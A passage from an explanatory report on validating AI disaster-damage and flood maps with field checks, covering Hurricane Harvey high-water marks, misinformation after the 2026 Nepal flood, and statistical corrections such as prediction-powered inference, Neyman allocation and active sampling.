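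The model's IoU against GFM was 52% on cropland but only 4% in built-up areas and 4% under trees. Kolluru and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the limits of 30-metre optical images, in which a single city cell mixes water, pavement and shadow, and tree canopy hides any water below it. That is plausible, but GFM excludes cities and dense vegetation, so a low score there can mean either that the model missed the water or that the reference had no water to match. Ground checks would be most useful in these places because neither satellite product can show which explanation is correct.

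The comparison can also go wrong. For a flood in Brazil, the first test against DSWx gave a precision of 4.9% and a recall of 4.6%. The two maps were misaligned, came from different times and used different definitions of water. After the researchers fixed these problems, precision rose to 82% and recall to 72%.

They also found a warning sign that can be checked without a reference. Maps with fewer than five separate patches of water per square kilometre of flood were consistently good, while maps with more than 15 were consistently poor. Flood managers could use the patch count to pick maps for manual review, although the cut-offs come from the same 19 floods and may not hold for others.

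### What remains to be measured on the ground

River gauges record the water level at a fixed point throughout a flood. They are the only common check that shows both how high the water peaked and when. But many rivers have few gauges or none, and a river gauge is of little use for checking a street that flooded because its drains overflowed.

High-water marks are the lines of seeds, debris or stain that a flood leaves at its highest level on walls, fences and tree bark. A surveyor can measure their height after the water has gone. The marks show the peak level even if it occurred at night between two satellite passes. But wind, rain, sun and residents cleaning their walls soon remove them. They also don't show how long the water stayed.

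Household surveys can establish what images don't show, such as whether water entered the house, what it ruined and whether the family can still live there. But interviewers usually arrive after memories have faded and some families have moved away. A photograph may show how deep the water was against a door or a car, but it is evidence only for one place at one moment, and only if the place and time are known.

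The choice of reference can change the overall assessment of a system. Kolluru and colleagues cite a re-evaluation of Google's AI flood forecasts in which researchers defined floods using observed river data instead of model output. For floods of a size expected about once in five years, the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20.

### Hurricane Harvey: 2,123 marks

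Hurricane Harvey reached the Texas coast on 25 August 2017 and then slowed, dropping over 1.5 metres of rain on some places in eight days. The US Geological Survey's *Characterization of Peak Streamflows and Flood Inundation of Selected Areas* (2018) describes how the agency worked with FEMA to reconstruct the flood. The flow was the highest on record at 40 of the 74 gauges the agency analysed.

The 74 gauges recorded their peaks between 27 August and 2 September, so no single satellite image could have shown the flood at its greatest extent everywhere. Even within the Brazos basin, a creek near Rosenberg peaked on 27 August and the river at Richmond peaked five days later.

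Field crews looked for high-water marks from 2 September to 5 October. They preferred marks far from the main channel, where waves and fast currents had disturbed the water less. They recorded each good mark with something more permanent, such as a nail or a line of paint, so that surveyors could return and measure its height. One debris line was on a telephone pole, 4.4 metres above the ground. The crews surveyed 2,123 marks and averaged neighbouring ones in some places, which left 1,258 water levels.

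To map a river, the analysts drew lines across the valley at the marks and gauges and interpolated a water surface between them. They then subtracted the ground height, taken from laser surveys with cells 1.4 to 3 metres wide. The map shows flooding wherever the water surface was higher than the ground, and the difference is the depth. The satellite method uses the same subtraction, but its water level comes from the apparent edge of the flood instead of from measurements.

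The 19 finished maps used 452 marks along about 2,090 kilometres of river and coast, an average of one every 4.6 kilometres. On the Brazos and its mapped tributaries, the spacing was about 6 kilometres. The analysts knew the height of the ground in far more detail than the height of the water, and USGS warns that the maps may be less accurate where marks are farther apart. The analysts did not use a hydraulic model, so the maps do not account for differences such as a tributary peaking earlier than the main river.

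Before drawing the maps, the mapmakers discarded high-water marks that they could not locate reliably or whose height differed greatly from others nearby. They also left out some marks from local flooding of small areas. Leaving these out makes sense for reconstructing the surface of a river, but it removes evidence of flooded streets elsewhere. The maps cover only selected rivers and a stretch of coast, so they can't be used to count all the structures Harvey flooded, which numbered more than 300,000.

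Another limit of high-water marks is that they exist only where there was water, so they can reveal flooded places that a satellite map missed but not dry places that it wrongly marked as flooded. To measure false alarms, surveyors also have to visit places without marks and establish that they stayed dry. Because the crews looked for clear marks instead of choosing locations at random, the share of marks that a map misses isn't an estimate of the share of flooded land that it misses.

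### Pakistan in 2022: a third of the country?

During the monsoon floods of 2022, Pakistani officials said that a third of the country was under water, and news media around the world repeated the claim. A third of Pakistan is more than 260,000 square kilometres. Satellite estimates put the flooded area at about a tenth of the country or less.

The true area may have been larger than these estimates, because clouds hide water from optical satellites and radar can miss it in towns. The total also depends on whether analysts count the water on one day or every cell that was wet at any time during the season. But missed water is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because most of the flooding was on open plains, where satellites work best, and it lasted for weeks. More likely, people confused the area under water with the much larger area affected by the disaster, which can include districts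 that are mostly dry.

Neither share measures how many households lost their homes. A hectare of flooded cotton and a hectare of flooded village add the same area to the map, though the village may contain dozens of houses and the cotton none. Heavy rain can also bring down a mud-brick house on ground that never floods. To count such losses, surveyors need a sample that includes some households outside the mapped water, just as the relief team in the district has to inspect unflagged buildings.

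### Turning residents' reports into data

Residents can report water where satellites detect it worst, such as on city streets and beneath trees. They can also report it under cloud and between satellite passes. But a person or software must work out what each message describes, where and when, before it can be used as an observation.

The first task is to classify the posts, because one that mentions a flood may be a sighting, a request for help, a prayer, a joke or a comment on last year's flood. Language models can do this in many languages. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) describes a large project of this kind, Google's Groundsource, which uses the AI model Gemini to turn millions of public reports into a dataset for predicting disasters, starting with flash floods in cities.

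Location is often harder to establish. Most posts carry no coordinates, so the software has to rely on place names in the text, and many towns share a name. The author may also be in another city, writing about a relative's street. A post that names only a town can support the claim that the town flooded, but it cannot confirm that a particular 20-metre cell on a map did. A photograph helps if an analyst can match a bridge, a shop sign or the line of the hills to a known place.

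Verification is the last step and takes the most human time. An analyst can look for separate reports from the same street, ask the sender for another picture, or compare the post with a gauge reading or satellite image. The number of posts is a poor measure of support, because ten copies of one video count as only one report.

Even if every report is verified, the reports are a poor basis for estimating the total amount of flooding. People report from places where they live and have a working phone, so the density of reports partly reflects the density of buildings, as it did with the text messages in Haiti. A neighbourhood without reports may be dry, uninhabited or cut off. Checking a random sample of posts would show what share are false, but not how many flooded streets have no post.

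### False images after the Nepal floods of 2026

On 26 August 2026, a flash flood struck the border region of Nepal and Tibet, probably after part of a glacier collapsed. It swept away settlements in the Nepali districts of Rasuwa and Nuwakot. Within hours, misleading videos were circulating alongside real ones. The Kathmandu Post's *In disaster aftermath, Nepal battles a flood of misinformation* (2026) reports that they added to the confusion while families searched for missing relatives and the authorities tried to work out the extent of the disaster.

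Some of the material was entirely artificial. One widely shared clip shows a wave hitting a village street. Atkinson examined it for the Australian news agency AAP in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* and noticed that a man briefly splits into two people and wrecked buildings turn into boulders. Google's detection software also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image and video generators add to their output.

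Other clips were older than the flood. A video shared as proof of sabotage, supposedly showing an aircraft bombing a dam, had been online since at least 10 May. Another showed an elephant rescuing a man from the water, but an Indian news outlet had posted it on 9 August, more than two weeks before the flood, and said it was from Assam.

Different checks exposed these fakes, and each check can miss some. A watermark is strong evidence that an image came from an AI tool, but its absence proves little, since not every generator adds one. The elephant clip could have passed a watermark test because the problem was its date and place. A search for earlier copies exposed it, but that search would not catch an older video that nobody had posted before. Looking for distorted figures works less well as generators improve.

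Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) investigated a pair of pictures that pose a more direct problem for damage assessment. They appeared to show a Nepali town before and after the flood, but both carried the watermark, so even the picture of the undamaged town was AI-generated. Damage mappers rely on this kind of comparison, and a person or AI system that looked only for differences between the two images would have found many. Without the watermark, an analyst would have to compare the "before" picture with an independent image of the town to catch the fake.

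Such images are sometimes free. After the flood, the satellite company Vantor published an open collection, which the investigator Benjamin Strick used to demonstrate how to check claims. In *OSINT Field Notes #12*, Strick (2026) recommends looking at cloud cover, viewing angle and capture time before opening an image. One recent scene covered the right area, but 94% of it was under cloud. Strick also cautions that capture time can differ from publication time, and that an old "before" image may make years of construction, a seasonal change in the river or an earlier disaster look like effects of this flood.

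## Correcting an AI total with a random sample of checks

The crews in Haiti and after Hurricane Harvey did not choose their sites at random, so their field checks could not be used to correct a total with a known margin of error. If the relief team in the invented district draws its 400 buildings at random, it can correct the AI's count with one line of arithmetic.

### Adding back the average residual

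Let *Y* be the true state of a building, 1 if it is severely damaged and 0 if not, and let *f* be the AI estimate, also 1 or 0. The difference estimator averages the AI estimates over the whole district and then adds the average residual of the inspected buildings:

estimated share = mean(*f*) over all buildings + mean(*Y* − *f*) over the inspected ones.

A typical sample of 400 contains 32 misses and 20 false alarms, so its residuals add up to 12. Multiplying this by 50 gives a correction of 600, which raises the AI's count from 4,000 to 4,600.

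Real samples vary around these numbers, but the estimate is right on average. Over repeated draws, the mean residual of a random sample averages out to the mean residual of the whole district, so

expected estimate = mean(*f*) + [mean(*Y*) − mean(*f*)] = mean(*Y*).

The AI's values cancel out on average, so the corrected total is unbiased whatever those values are. If the AI had flagged all 20,000 buildings, every building without severe damage would have a residual of −1, and the correction would subtract 15,400 buildings on average, leaving the true total of 4,600.

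The proof requires a random sample and AI values that don't depend on which buildings the team inspected. The residuals also have to come from the same map as the total. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, warns that companies update language models without notice, so one version may score the checked items and a later one the rest. If a new damage map comes out, the relief team can look up the new values for its 400 inspected buildings and recalculate the residuals without revisiting any of them.

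How far a single estimate strays from the truth depends on the residuals. The team knows mean(*f*) exactly, because the AI has given every building a value. All the chance variation therefore comes from the sampled residuals, and the variance of the estimate is Var(*Y* − *f*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of checks. For inspections alone it is Var(*Y*) / *n*. (Both formulas leave out the finite-population adjustment, which would shorten the district's intervals by about 1%.)

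In the district, 8% of buildings have a residual of +1 and 5% have a residual of −1, so the variance of the residuals is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.129, compared with 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177 for the damage itself. The correction therefore narrows the 95% interval from ±825 buildings to ±704.

For a yes-or-no estimate, the variance of the residuals is the AI's error rate minus the square of its bias. Overall accuracy therefore matters a good deal for the corrected total, unlike for the raw count. For example, the AI with 600 extra false alarms happened to get the total right, but the team can't know that and still has to estimate a correction. Because this AI is wrong about 16% of buildings instead of 13%, the interval around its corrected total is wider, at ±784.

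### Giving the AI less weight

Suppose the 400 inspections include 88 flagged buildings instead of the expected 80. Of these, 66 are severely damaged and 22 are false alarms. The 312 unflagged buildings include 31 severely damaged ones that the AI missed. Without the AI, the team would multiply the 97 severely damaged buildings in the sample by 50 and report 4,850. That is 250 too high, because the sample contains too many flagged buildings.

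The difference estimator gives 4,000 + 50 × (31 − 22) = 4,450, which is 150 too low. It subtracts one damaged building for each of the eight surplus flagged buildings in the sample. This is too much, because replacing an unflagged building in the sample with a flagged one raises the expected number of damaged buildings by only 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

Putting a weight λ on the AI estimates solves this:

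estimated share = λ · mean(*f*) over all buildings + mean(*Y* − λ*f*) over the inspected ones.

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it is inspections alone. The AI's values cancel on average for any fixed λ, so the team is free to pick the one that gives the smallest variance. The variance is

[Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*)] / *n*,

where the covariance, Cov(*Y*, *f*), measures how strongly the true values and the AI estimates rise and fall together. The minimum is at

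λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) / Var(*f*),

which is also the slope of the best straight line for predicting *Y* from *f*. At that point the variance is (1 − ρ²) Var(*Y*) / *n*, where ρ is the correlation between *Y* and *f*.

In the district, the covariance is 0.15 − 0.23 × 0.20 = 0.104 and Var(*f*) is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so λ is 0.65. For a yes-or-no AI, λ is always the precision minus the miss rate. Scaling up the unlucky sample gives 88 × 50 = 4,400 flagged buildings, 400 more than the actual number, so the weighted estimate is 4,850 − 0.65 × 400 = 4,590. Over repeated samples, the 95% interval is ±649.

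The team can get the same answer without λ by applying the precision it found to all the flagged buildings and the miss rate it found to all the unflagged ones: 4,000 × 66/88 + 16,000 × 31/312 = 4,590. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and a team can do it on paper in the field.

Using the AI at full weight can be worse than ignoring it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when unchecked items are plentiful, the plain difference estimator helps only if Var(*f*) is less than 2 Cov(*Y*, *f*), that is, if the best λ is above one half. For an AI that flagged 4,000 buildings at random, the best λ would be zero, and using the AI at full weight would widen the team's interval from ±825 to ±1,138.

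### What the AI is worth in inspections

The effective sample size is the number of checks the team would need to reach the same accuracy without the AI. With the best λ, it is *n* / (1 − ρ²). In the district, ρ is 0.62 and ρ² is 0.38, so the effective sample size for the 400 checks is 400 / 0.618, or about 647.

| Method | 95% interval for the total | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | ±825 | 400 |
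| Difference estimator (λ = 1) | ±704 | 549 |
| Weighted estimator (λ = 0.65) | ±649 | 647 |

The map thus saves the team 247 inspections, which could be days of work. But the interval is only 21% shorter, because its length is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective sample size.

Weak proxies add very little. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to 10% more checks, and a correlation of 0.5 to 33% more. A correlation of 0.71 is equivalent to doubling the sample, and 0.9 to making it about five times as large. The volunteers' map of Port-au-Prince was a somewhat weaker proxy than the district's AI. If we take Spence and Saito's oblique photographs as the truth, ρ² at their 60 intersections was 0.30, so 400 random checks combined with the map would have been as precise as about 575 without it.

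The weighted estimator typically needs about 120 inspections to be more accurate than the raw AI count, while an estimate from inspections alone needs about 200. With fewer than 120, correcting the total is likely to make it less accurate, although it lets the team estimate how uncertain the corrected total is.

A correction can also increase the error when the AI's bias is already tiny. Salerno and colleagues corrected their Florida turnout figures using the true race of 20% of the voters. The error fell from 1.7 percentage points to 0.6 for the group "Other" and from 1.0 to 0.02 for white voters. For Black voters, the correction raised the error from 0.1 points to 0.2.

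### From double sampling to PPI

Survey statisticians have long used this idea. In double sampling, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1938, the investigator measures a cheap quantity on a large sample and an expensive one on a small part of it, then uses the relation between the two. In 1943, Bose described the expensive quantity as "sometimes difficult or uneconomic to measure directly". Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the difference estimator in 1976. The weighted version is the generalised regression estimator, for which the cheap information usually came from a census or administrative records.

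Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed the same correction for machine-learning output in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and named it PPI. Later that year, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic added the weight λ in *PPI++*. Their version averages the AI estimates over the unchecked items only, so the best λ is smaller by a factor of 1 + *n*/*N*, where *N* is the number of unchecked items. In the district, λ would be 0.64 instead of 0.65, and the estimate would be the same.

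Mozer shows that the old and new formulas are identical and criticizes the PPI literature for not fully acknowledging this. The criticism is a little unfair to the original PPI paper, which identifies its estimator of a mean as the difference estimator. It applies better to *PPI++*, which describes the survey methods as limited to simple quantities and making no use of machine learning, even though Breidt and Opsomer had published a review of survey estimation with modern prediction techniques in 2017.

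PPI is partly new, however, because it takes predictions from a system whose workings and training data may be secret, and makes no assumptions about them. A survey statistician would typically fit an explicit model to the sample, using known facts about each item, and could then examine where the model fitted badly.

PPI can also correct quantities other than means and totals. Suppose the team wants the median repair cost, and the AI has estimated a cost for every building. To test a candidate value such as $10,000, the team finds the share of all buildings that the AI puts at or below it. The team then corrects this share by adding the true share minus the AI's share among the inspected buildings. If 50% falls within the corrected share's margin of error, $10,000 belongs in the confidence interval. Repeating this for a range of candidates gives the whole interval. A similar step corrects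 regression coefficients, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* adds weights for respondents who had different chances of selection.

Survey research, in turn, offers PPI users variance formulas for many sampling designs, rules for allocating a limited number of checks, and routine comparisons of residuals between groups. Mozer shows why these comparisons matter. In a trial of a writing course, an AI might score essays by students who took the course half a point too low and score the others correctly. If the two groups are the same size, a single correction from all the hand-graded essays adds a quarter of a point to every score. The estimated benefit of the course is still half a point too low, and grading more essays by hand does not change that. The researchers need a separate correction for each group. Similarly, one correction for the whole district cannot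 show whether the hillside lost more buildings than the valley if the AI errs differently in the two places.

### When there are only a few checks

The interval of ±649 assumes that the team knows the best λ. In practice, the team has to estimate λ from the same inspections, so its value is noisy. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proved that the tuned estimator is never worse than checks alone in the limit as the number of checks grows. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when the number of checks is finite.

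For normally distributed data, they found that tuning helps only if the correlation between the AI estimates and the truth is greater than 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.24 for 20 checks and 0.05 for 400. If the AI is useless, estimating λ raises the variance by about 5% with 20 checks and 0.25% with 400, so the district team risks little by tuning.

On real data, PPI++ can need more checks than the formula predicts. Mani and colleagues also used predictions from AlphaFold, an AI system for protein structures. These predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, so by the formula PPI++ should have been ahead from the fourth check, but in the experiment it took at least ten.

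The confidence intervals are a bigger worry than the estimates. The usual formula subtracts a term for the AI's contribution from the variance of the checks alone. That term can't be negative, so the interval is always shorter than one based on the checks alone, even if the AI's predictions are random and make the estimate worse. With 20 AlphaFold checks, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

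Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting. The analyst splits the checks in half, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias that comes from using the same checks twice, and in the experiments the intervals were about as reliable as those from checks alone. But each λ is estimated from half as many checks, which raises the threshold for 20 checks from 0.24 to 0.35.

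No choice of λ helps when the sample contains too few errors to learn from. In the district, a random sample of 20 buildings has a 19% chance of including none that the AI missed. The team would then conclude that the AI misses nothing and calculate its interval on that basis.

Another option is to fix λ before the inspections, using experience from earlier disasters. The choice does not need to be exact. The Port-au-Prince comparison gives a λ of 0.57, which would produce an interval of ±652 in the district, compared with ±649 at the best value. Any λ between 0.4 and 0.9 keeps the interval below ±680. *FAB-PPI*, by Cortinovis and Caron, develops a more formal way to use earlier knowledge. Its intervals are shorter than those of ordinary PPI if the predictions are about as good as expected, and they keep their coverage if the expectation was wrong.

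### Training the AI on the same inspections

Retraining the AI on the same 400 inspected buildings used for the correction can make the interval too narrow. If the model memorises all 400, every residual is zero, and so is the correction. The calculated interval then has zero width, even though the AI may be as wrong as before about the other 19,600 buildings. Less extreme overfitting also makes the interval too narrow, but by a smaller amount. Song and colleagues found that when they reused training data to correct house prices predicted from satellite images, the intervals were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should have.

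The simple remedy is to train on 200 inspections and correct with the other 200, which wastes half of them at each step. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, use every check for both purposes. Applied to the district, their method would work like this:

1. Divide the 400 inspected buildings at random into ten groups of 40.
2. Set one group aside, train a model on the other 360 buildings, and calculate the residuals for the 40 that the model has not seen. Do this once for each group.
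3. Average the ten models' estimates over the uninspected buildings, and add the mean of the 400 residuals.

Each residual comes from a building that was not used to train the model that assessed it, so the errors are typical of those on uninspected buildings and the estimate stays unbiased.

Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction by estimating the share of Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, with field visits to between 319 and 957 parcels of land as the ground truth. It gave shorter confidence intervals than either a single split or the field visits alone.

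Cross-prediction helps little unless the available data predict the outcome well. One simulation with 100 checks measured how much the lower end of the interval varied between samples. When the data determined the outcome completely, its standard deviation was 0.06 with cross-prediction and 0.21 with the checks alone. When the data could explain half of the variation, the figures were 0.18 and 0.19, which is hardly any gain. When the data were irrelevant, cross-prediction was worse, at 0.27 compared with 0.21. A team with a few hundred inspections would usually do better to correct an existing AI map than to train a new model.

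### Crop yields from field photographs

Some crop insurance in sub-Saharan Africa depends on the average yield of a zone. To estimate it, workers take crop cuts in randomly chosen fields at harvest time, cutting and weighing the crop from a small patch. In *Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation*, Li, Irgau and colleagues asked how much photographs of additional fields could improve this estimate. They had photographs and crop cuts that the insurance company Pula collected from nearly 20,000 rice and maize fields.

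The researchers trained a neural network to estimate yield from a photograph, splitting the fields into five groups so that no field's estimate came from a model trained on that field. They then adjusted the estimates for each field's location and applied PPI++ in each zone, some of which had only 20 fields. The effective sample size rose by 73% for rice in Nigeria, by 12% for maize in both Zambian seasons and by 23% for maize in Zimbabwe.

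The maize results are safer to rely on than the rice result. Within a typical zone, the photographs explained about 14% of the variation in maize yields in Zambia and 26% in Zimbabwe. With four extra photographed fields for every field with a crop cut, the study's formula predicts gains of about 13% and 26%, close to what the researchers found. For rice, the photographs explained 20% of the variation, which should give a gain of about 19%, but the study found 73%. The rice data cover only 29 zones, and the margin of error is wide enough to include the study's own theoretical estimate.

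Across all the Nigerian zones, the photographs explained 67% of the variation in rice yields. That higher figure is of little use to the insurer, who wants the average yield in each zone, because much of it comes from differences between zones. Similarly, a damage map that clearly shows which neighbourhoods had the most damage may improve the estimate of the district's total much more than the estimate for any single neighbourhood.

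The intervals were slightly less reliable than those from crop cuts alone. For maize in Zimbabwe, they contained the true average 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.3% for crop cuts alone. Both fall short of 95%, probably because many maize fields yield almost nothing and a few yield a lot, so a small sample can easily be unrepresentative.

Pula had no photographs of fields without crop cuts, so the researchers simulated such fields by drawing repeatedly from the fields they had. The simulated fields therefore resemble the measured ones. An insurer can achieve the same resemblance in practice by photographing many fields and choosing at random which of them get a crop cut. If workers instead take crop cuts from the fields nearest the road and only photograph the rest, the gains in the study no longer apply.

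## Deciding how many checks to spend where

In a simple random sample of 400 buildings, the number of flagged buildings inspected depends on chance. The team can instead fix that number in advance, but then it has to work out what to choose.

### Two lists instead of one

A stratum is a group of items sampled separately from the others. In the district, the team lists the 4,000 flagged buildings and the 16,000 unflagged ones separately and draws at random from each list. It then scales up the damaged share in each sample to the full list, as in post-stratification.

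Any fixed split gives an unbiased estimate as long as both lists get some checks. The split only affects the variance:

variance of the estimated share = Σ *W*ₕ² *S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ.

Here *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of all buildings, *n*ₕ is its number of checks, and *S*ₕ is its spread, meaning the standard deviation of the true values within it. If a share *p* of a stratum is damaged, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero when all or none of the buildings are damaged and largest when half are. The spread is 0.433 for the flagged buildings, of which 75% are damaged, and 0.300 for the unflagged ones, of which 10% are damaged.

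One more check in a stratum lowers the variance by about *W*ₕ²*S*ₕ² / *n*ₕ². As long as this reduction is larger in one stratum than in the other, the team gains by moving a check there. It can gain nothing more once the reductions are equal, which happens when

*n*ₕ ∝ *W*ₕ · *S*ₕ.

Neyman published this rule, now called Neyman allocation, in 1934. In the district, the products are 0.2 × 0.433 = 0.087 for flagged buildings and 0.8 × 0.300 = 0.240 for unflagged ones, so about 106 checks go to flagged buildings and 294 to unflagged ones.

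| Split of the 400 checks | Flagged | Unflagged | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 106 | 294 | ±640 |
| In proportion to size | 80 | 320 | ±649 |
| Half and half | 200 | 200 | ±707 |
| Mostly flagged | 300 | 100 | ±961 |

Nearly three quarters of the checks go to buildings the AI did not flag as damaged. The unflagged list is four times as long as the flagged list, so uncertainty about its miss rate affects four times as many buildings. The flagged list still gets more than its proportional share of 80 checks, because each flagged building is harder to predict than an unflagged one. A team that puts 300 checks on flagged buildings ends up with a wider interval than the ±825 it would get by ignoring the AI.

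The best split improves on a proportional split only about as much as 11 extra inspections would, because the two spreads are similar. If the AI were wrong about only 1% of the unflagged buildings, their spread would fall to about 0.1. The best split would then be close to half and half, with an interval of ±326 compared with ±418 for a proportional split.

The team needs only a rough estimate of the spreads to choose a good split, because any number of flagged checks between 70 and 150 keeps the district's interval below ±660.

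### When some checks cost more

An inspector can often confirm a heap of rubble from the street. Ruling out severe damage in a building that looks intact may mean going inside to examine the columns. If a check in stratum *h* costs *c*ₕ, the team should compare the reduction in variance per unit of cost, which leads to

*n*ₕ ∝ *W*ₕ · *S*ₕ / √*c*ₕ.

Suppose a flagged building costs one unit to inspect and an unflagged one costs four. A budget of 400 units then buys about 61 flagged and 85 unflagged checks, and the interval widens to ±1,110. Splitting the checks in proportion to group size would give ±1,196.

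The number of checks in a stratum is inversely proportional to the square root of the price per check, so a fourfold price only halves the number relative to the other stratum. The unflagged buildings still take up 85% of the money. Skipping them because they are expensive would bring back the error of inspecting only flagged buildings.

### Correcting the area on a map

Agencies that measure deforestation from satellite images have the same problem with pixels that the relief team has with flagged buildings. In *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014) recommend using the map's classes as strata. Analysts draw random pixels from each class, use better evidence to determine what happened there, and use the results to correct the mapped area.

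Their worked example covers 900,000 hectares, of which the map marks 18,000 as deforested. These are the results for 640 checked pixels:

| Class on the map | Hectares | Pixels checked | Found to be deforested | Estimated deforestation (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 18,000 | 75 | 66 | 15,840 |
| Forest gain | 13,500 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable forest | 288,000 | 165 | 1 | 1,745 |
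| Stable non-forest | 580,500 | 325 | 2 | 3,572 |

The corrected area is 21,158 hectares, with a 95% interval of ±6,158 hectares. Three missed pixels account for a quarter of the estimate and about 95% of its variance. Each covers less than a tenth of a hectare, but they were drawn from the stable non-forest class, where each sampled pixel represents almost 1,800 hectares.

If the draw had included none of the three, the analysts would have reported 15,840 hectares with an interval of about ±1,330. The estimate would look far more precise but would probably be much too low. If the true miss rates are those in the sample, about one draw in 20 would do this. The interval is therefore least trustworthy when it is based on very few misses, even if it is short.

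It helps to divide the huge stratum so that most of the misses fall in a small part of it, such as a strip of forest along existing clearings. Checking more pixels in the deforestation class would hardly help, since that class contributes only 5% of the variance.

The same would work in the district. If the team could use building type to pick out 4,000 unflagged buildings that contain 1,200 of the 1,600 misses, Neyman allocation across the three strata would give ±560 instead of ±640, a much larger gain than the team got from adjusting the split between two strata.

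### A probability for every building

Dividing the strata further and further eventually leaves each building with its own inclusion probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, develop this approach, known as active inference. A computer decides independently for each building whether to have it inspected, with a higher probability where the AI is likely to be wrong. The estimate is

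estimated share = (1/*N*) Σ [ *f*ᵢ + (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) · *ξ*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ ],

where the sum runs over all *N* buildings, *π*ᵢ is the inclusion probability, and *ξ*ᵢ is 1 if the building is inspected and 0 if not. A residual with a one-in-ten chance of entering the sample counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts exactly once. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any probabilities above zero. If every building has a probability of 2%, the formula is essentially the difference estimator.

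The best probability of checking an item is proportional to the square root of its expected squared residual, which is Neyman's rule applied to single items. Nobody knows that quantity in advance, so the method uses the AI's own uncertainty instead. If the AI gives a building a probability *p* of severe damage, the building's uncertainty score is 2 · min(*p*, 1 − *p*). A building at 50% scores 1 and one at 5% scores 0.1, so the first is ten times as likely to be inspected. For numerical quantities such as repair costs, the analyst trains a second model on past cases to predict how large the AI's error will be.

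For yes-or-no damage, this rule assigns too few inspections to confident cases, even if the AI's probabilities are perfectly accurate. The expected squared residual is then min(*p*, 1 − *p*), and the best rule makes the chance of inspection proportional to its square root. The building at 50% should be only about three times as likely to be inspected as the one at 5%.

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on three datasets whose true values they already had. They compared it with uniform sampling, which gives every item the same probability but uses the same AI predictions:

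- In a Pew Research Center survey on how Americans rated the messaging of Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, active inference needed about 25% fewer answers for an equally short interval.
- In Californian census data, where the target was the relation between age and income, it needed over 60% fewer.
- For a relation between two properties of proteins, with predictions from AlphaFold, it needed 20 to 25% fewer.

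If the method saves 25% of the checks, a team that still uses its full budget gets an interval about 13% shorter. The census result stands out, perhaps because errors in predicted income are very uneven and because people of different ages affect the slope to different degrees. Both would give the method more to gain from choosing whom to ask.

A practical drawback of active inference for field teams is that the number of inspections varies, because buildings are selected separately at random. With a budget of 400 inspections, the actual number would usually fall between about 360 and 440. Stratified sampling sets the exact number in advance.

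### What one confident mistake can do

The estimator is unbiased even if the AI's uncertainty scores are bad, but its variance can become very large. Suppose 200 of the district's 1,600 missed buildings collapsed under intact roofs. The AI rates these buildings as almost certainly sound, so each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked instead of 1 in 50.

In 82% of surveys, none of the 200 enters the sample. The estimate is then 200 buildings too low on average, and the team can't tell this from the data. In the other 18%, usually one does. Its residual counts 1,000 times, so the estimate jumps to about 800 too high. These errors average out over many surveys, but the team carries out only one.

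These 200 buildings alone would add an uncertainty of ±876, which is more than the whole interval under Neyman allocation. With uniform sampling, they would add ±194.

Setting a minimum probability prevents the worst of this. Zrnic and Candès mix the two rules, for example by averaging the active and uniform probabilities for each building. With this even mix, no building in the district can count more than 100 times. The 200 buildings then have a probability of just over 1%, so each counts about 95 times if drawn, and their contribution falls to ±269.

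### How far to trust the uncertainty scores

An even mix loses some of the gain when the AI is good, and may still be worse than uniform sampling when the AI is bad. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mix from data instead of guessing. They first check some items to learn how large the AI's errors are, and count these checks as part of the budget. Then they calculate the variance that each mix would produce and pick the mix with the lowest.

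The estimated errors may be wrong too, especially after only a few checks. The method therefore assumes they are off by some total amount, spread over the items in the most harmful way, and picks the mix of uniform and active sampling that does best in this worst case. When the first checks reveal little about the errors, the mix is close to uniform sampling. As more checks come in, it moves towards active sampling.

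Li and colleagues tried this on the Pew and census data and on three collections of texts that GPT-4o had labeled for political leaning, politeness or misinformation, with a confidence score for each label. With a poorly trained model, ordinary active sampling estimated Biden's approval less precisely than uniform sampling did. In the text tasks, ordinary active sampling often produced wide intervals, because GPT-4o's confidence scores were too high and some inclusion probabilities became very small. The robust version was essentially never worse than uniform or ordinary active sampling, and in some cases it was clearly better than both.

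The method's guarantee holds only for large samples, and the result depends on how much error the analyst allows for. Allowing for too much makes the sampling nearly uniform, while allowing for too little removes the protection against that error.

The recommended method is geometric mixing, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. Halfway between the two rules, the inclusion probability is proportional to the square root of the uncertainty score, which is the best rule for a well-calibrated yes-or-no AI. This may partly explain why the geometric mix did best in the Pew tests. But it offers weaker protection against extreme scores. In the example of the 200 buildings, each would still count over 200 times at the halfway point, and a building with an uncertainty score of exactly zero would never be inspected. A team that uses geometric mixing should also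 set a minimum probability.

### Learning the sampling rule

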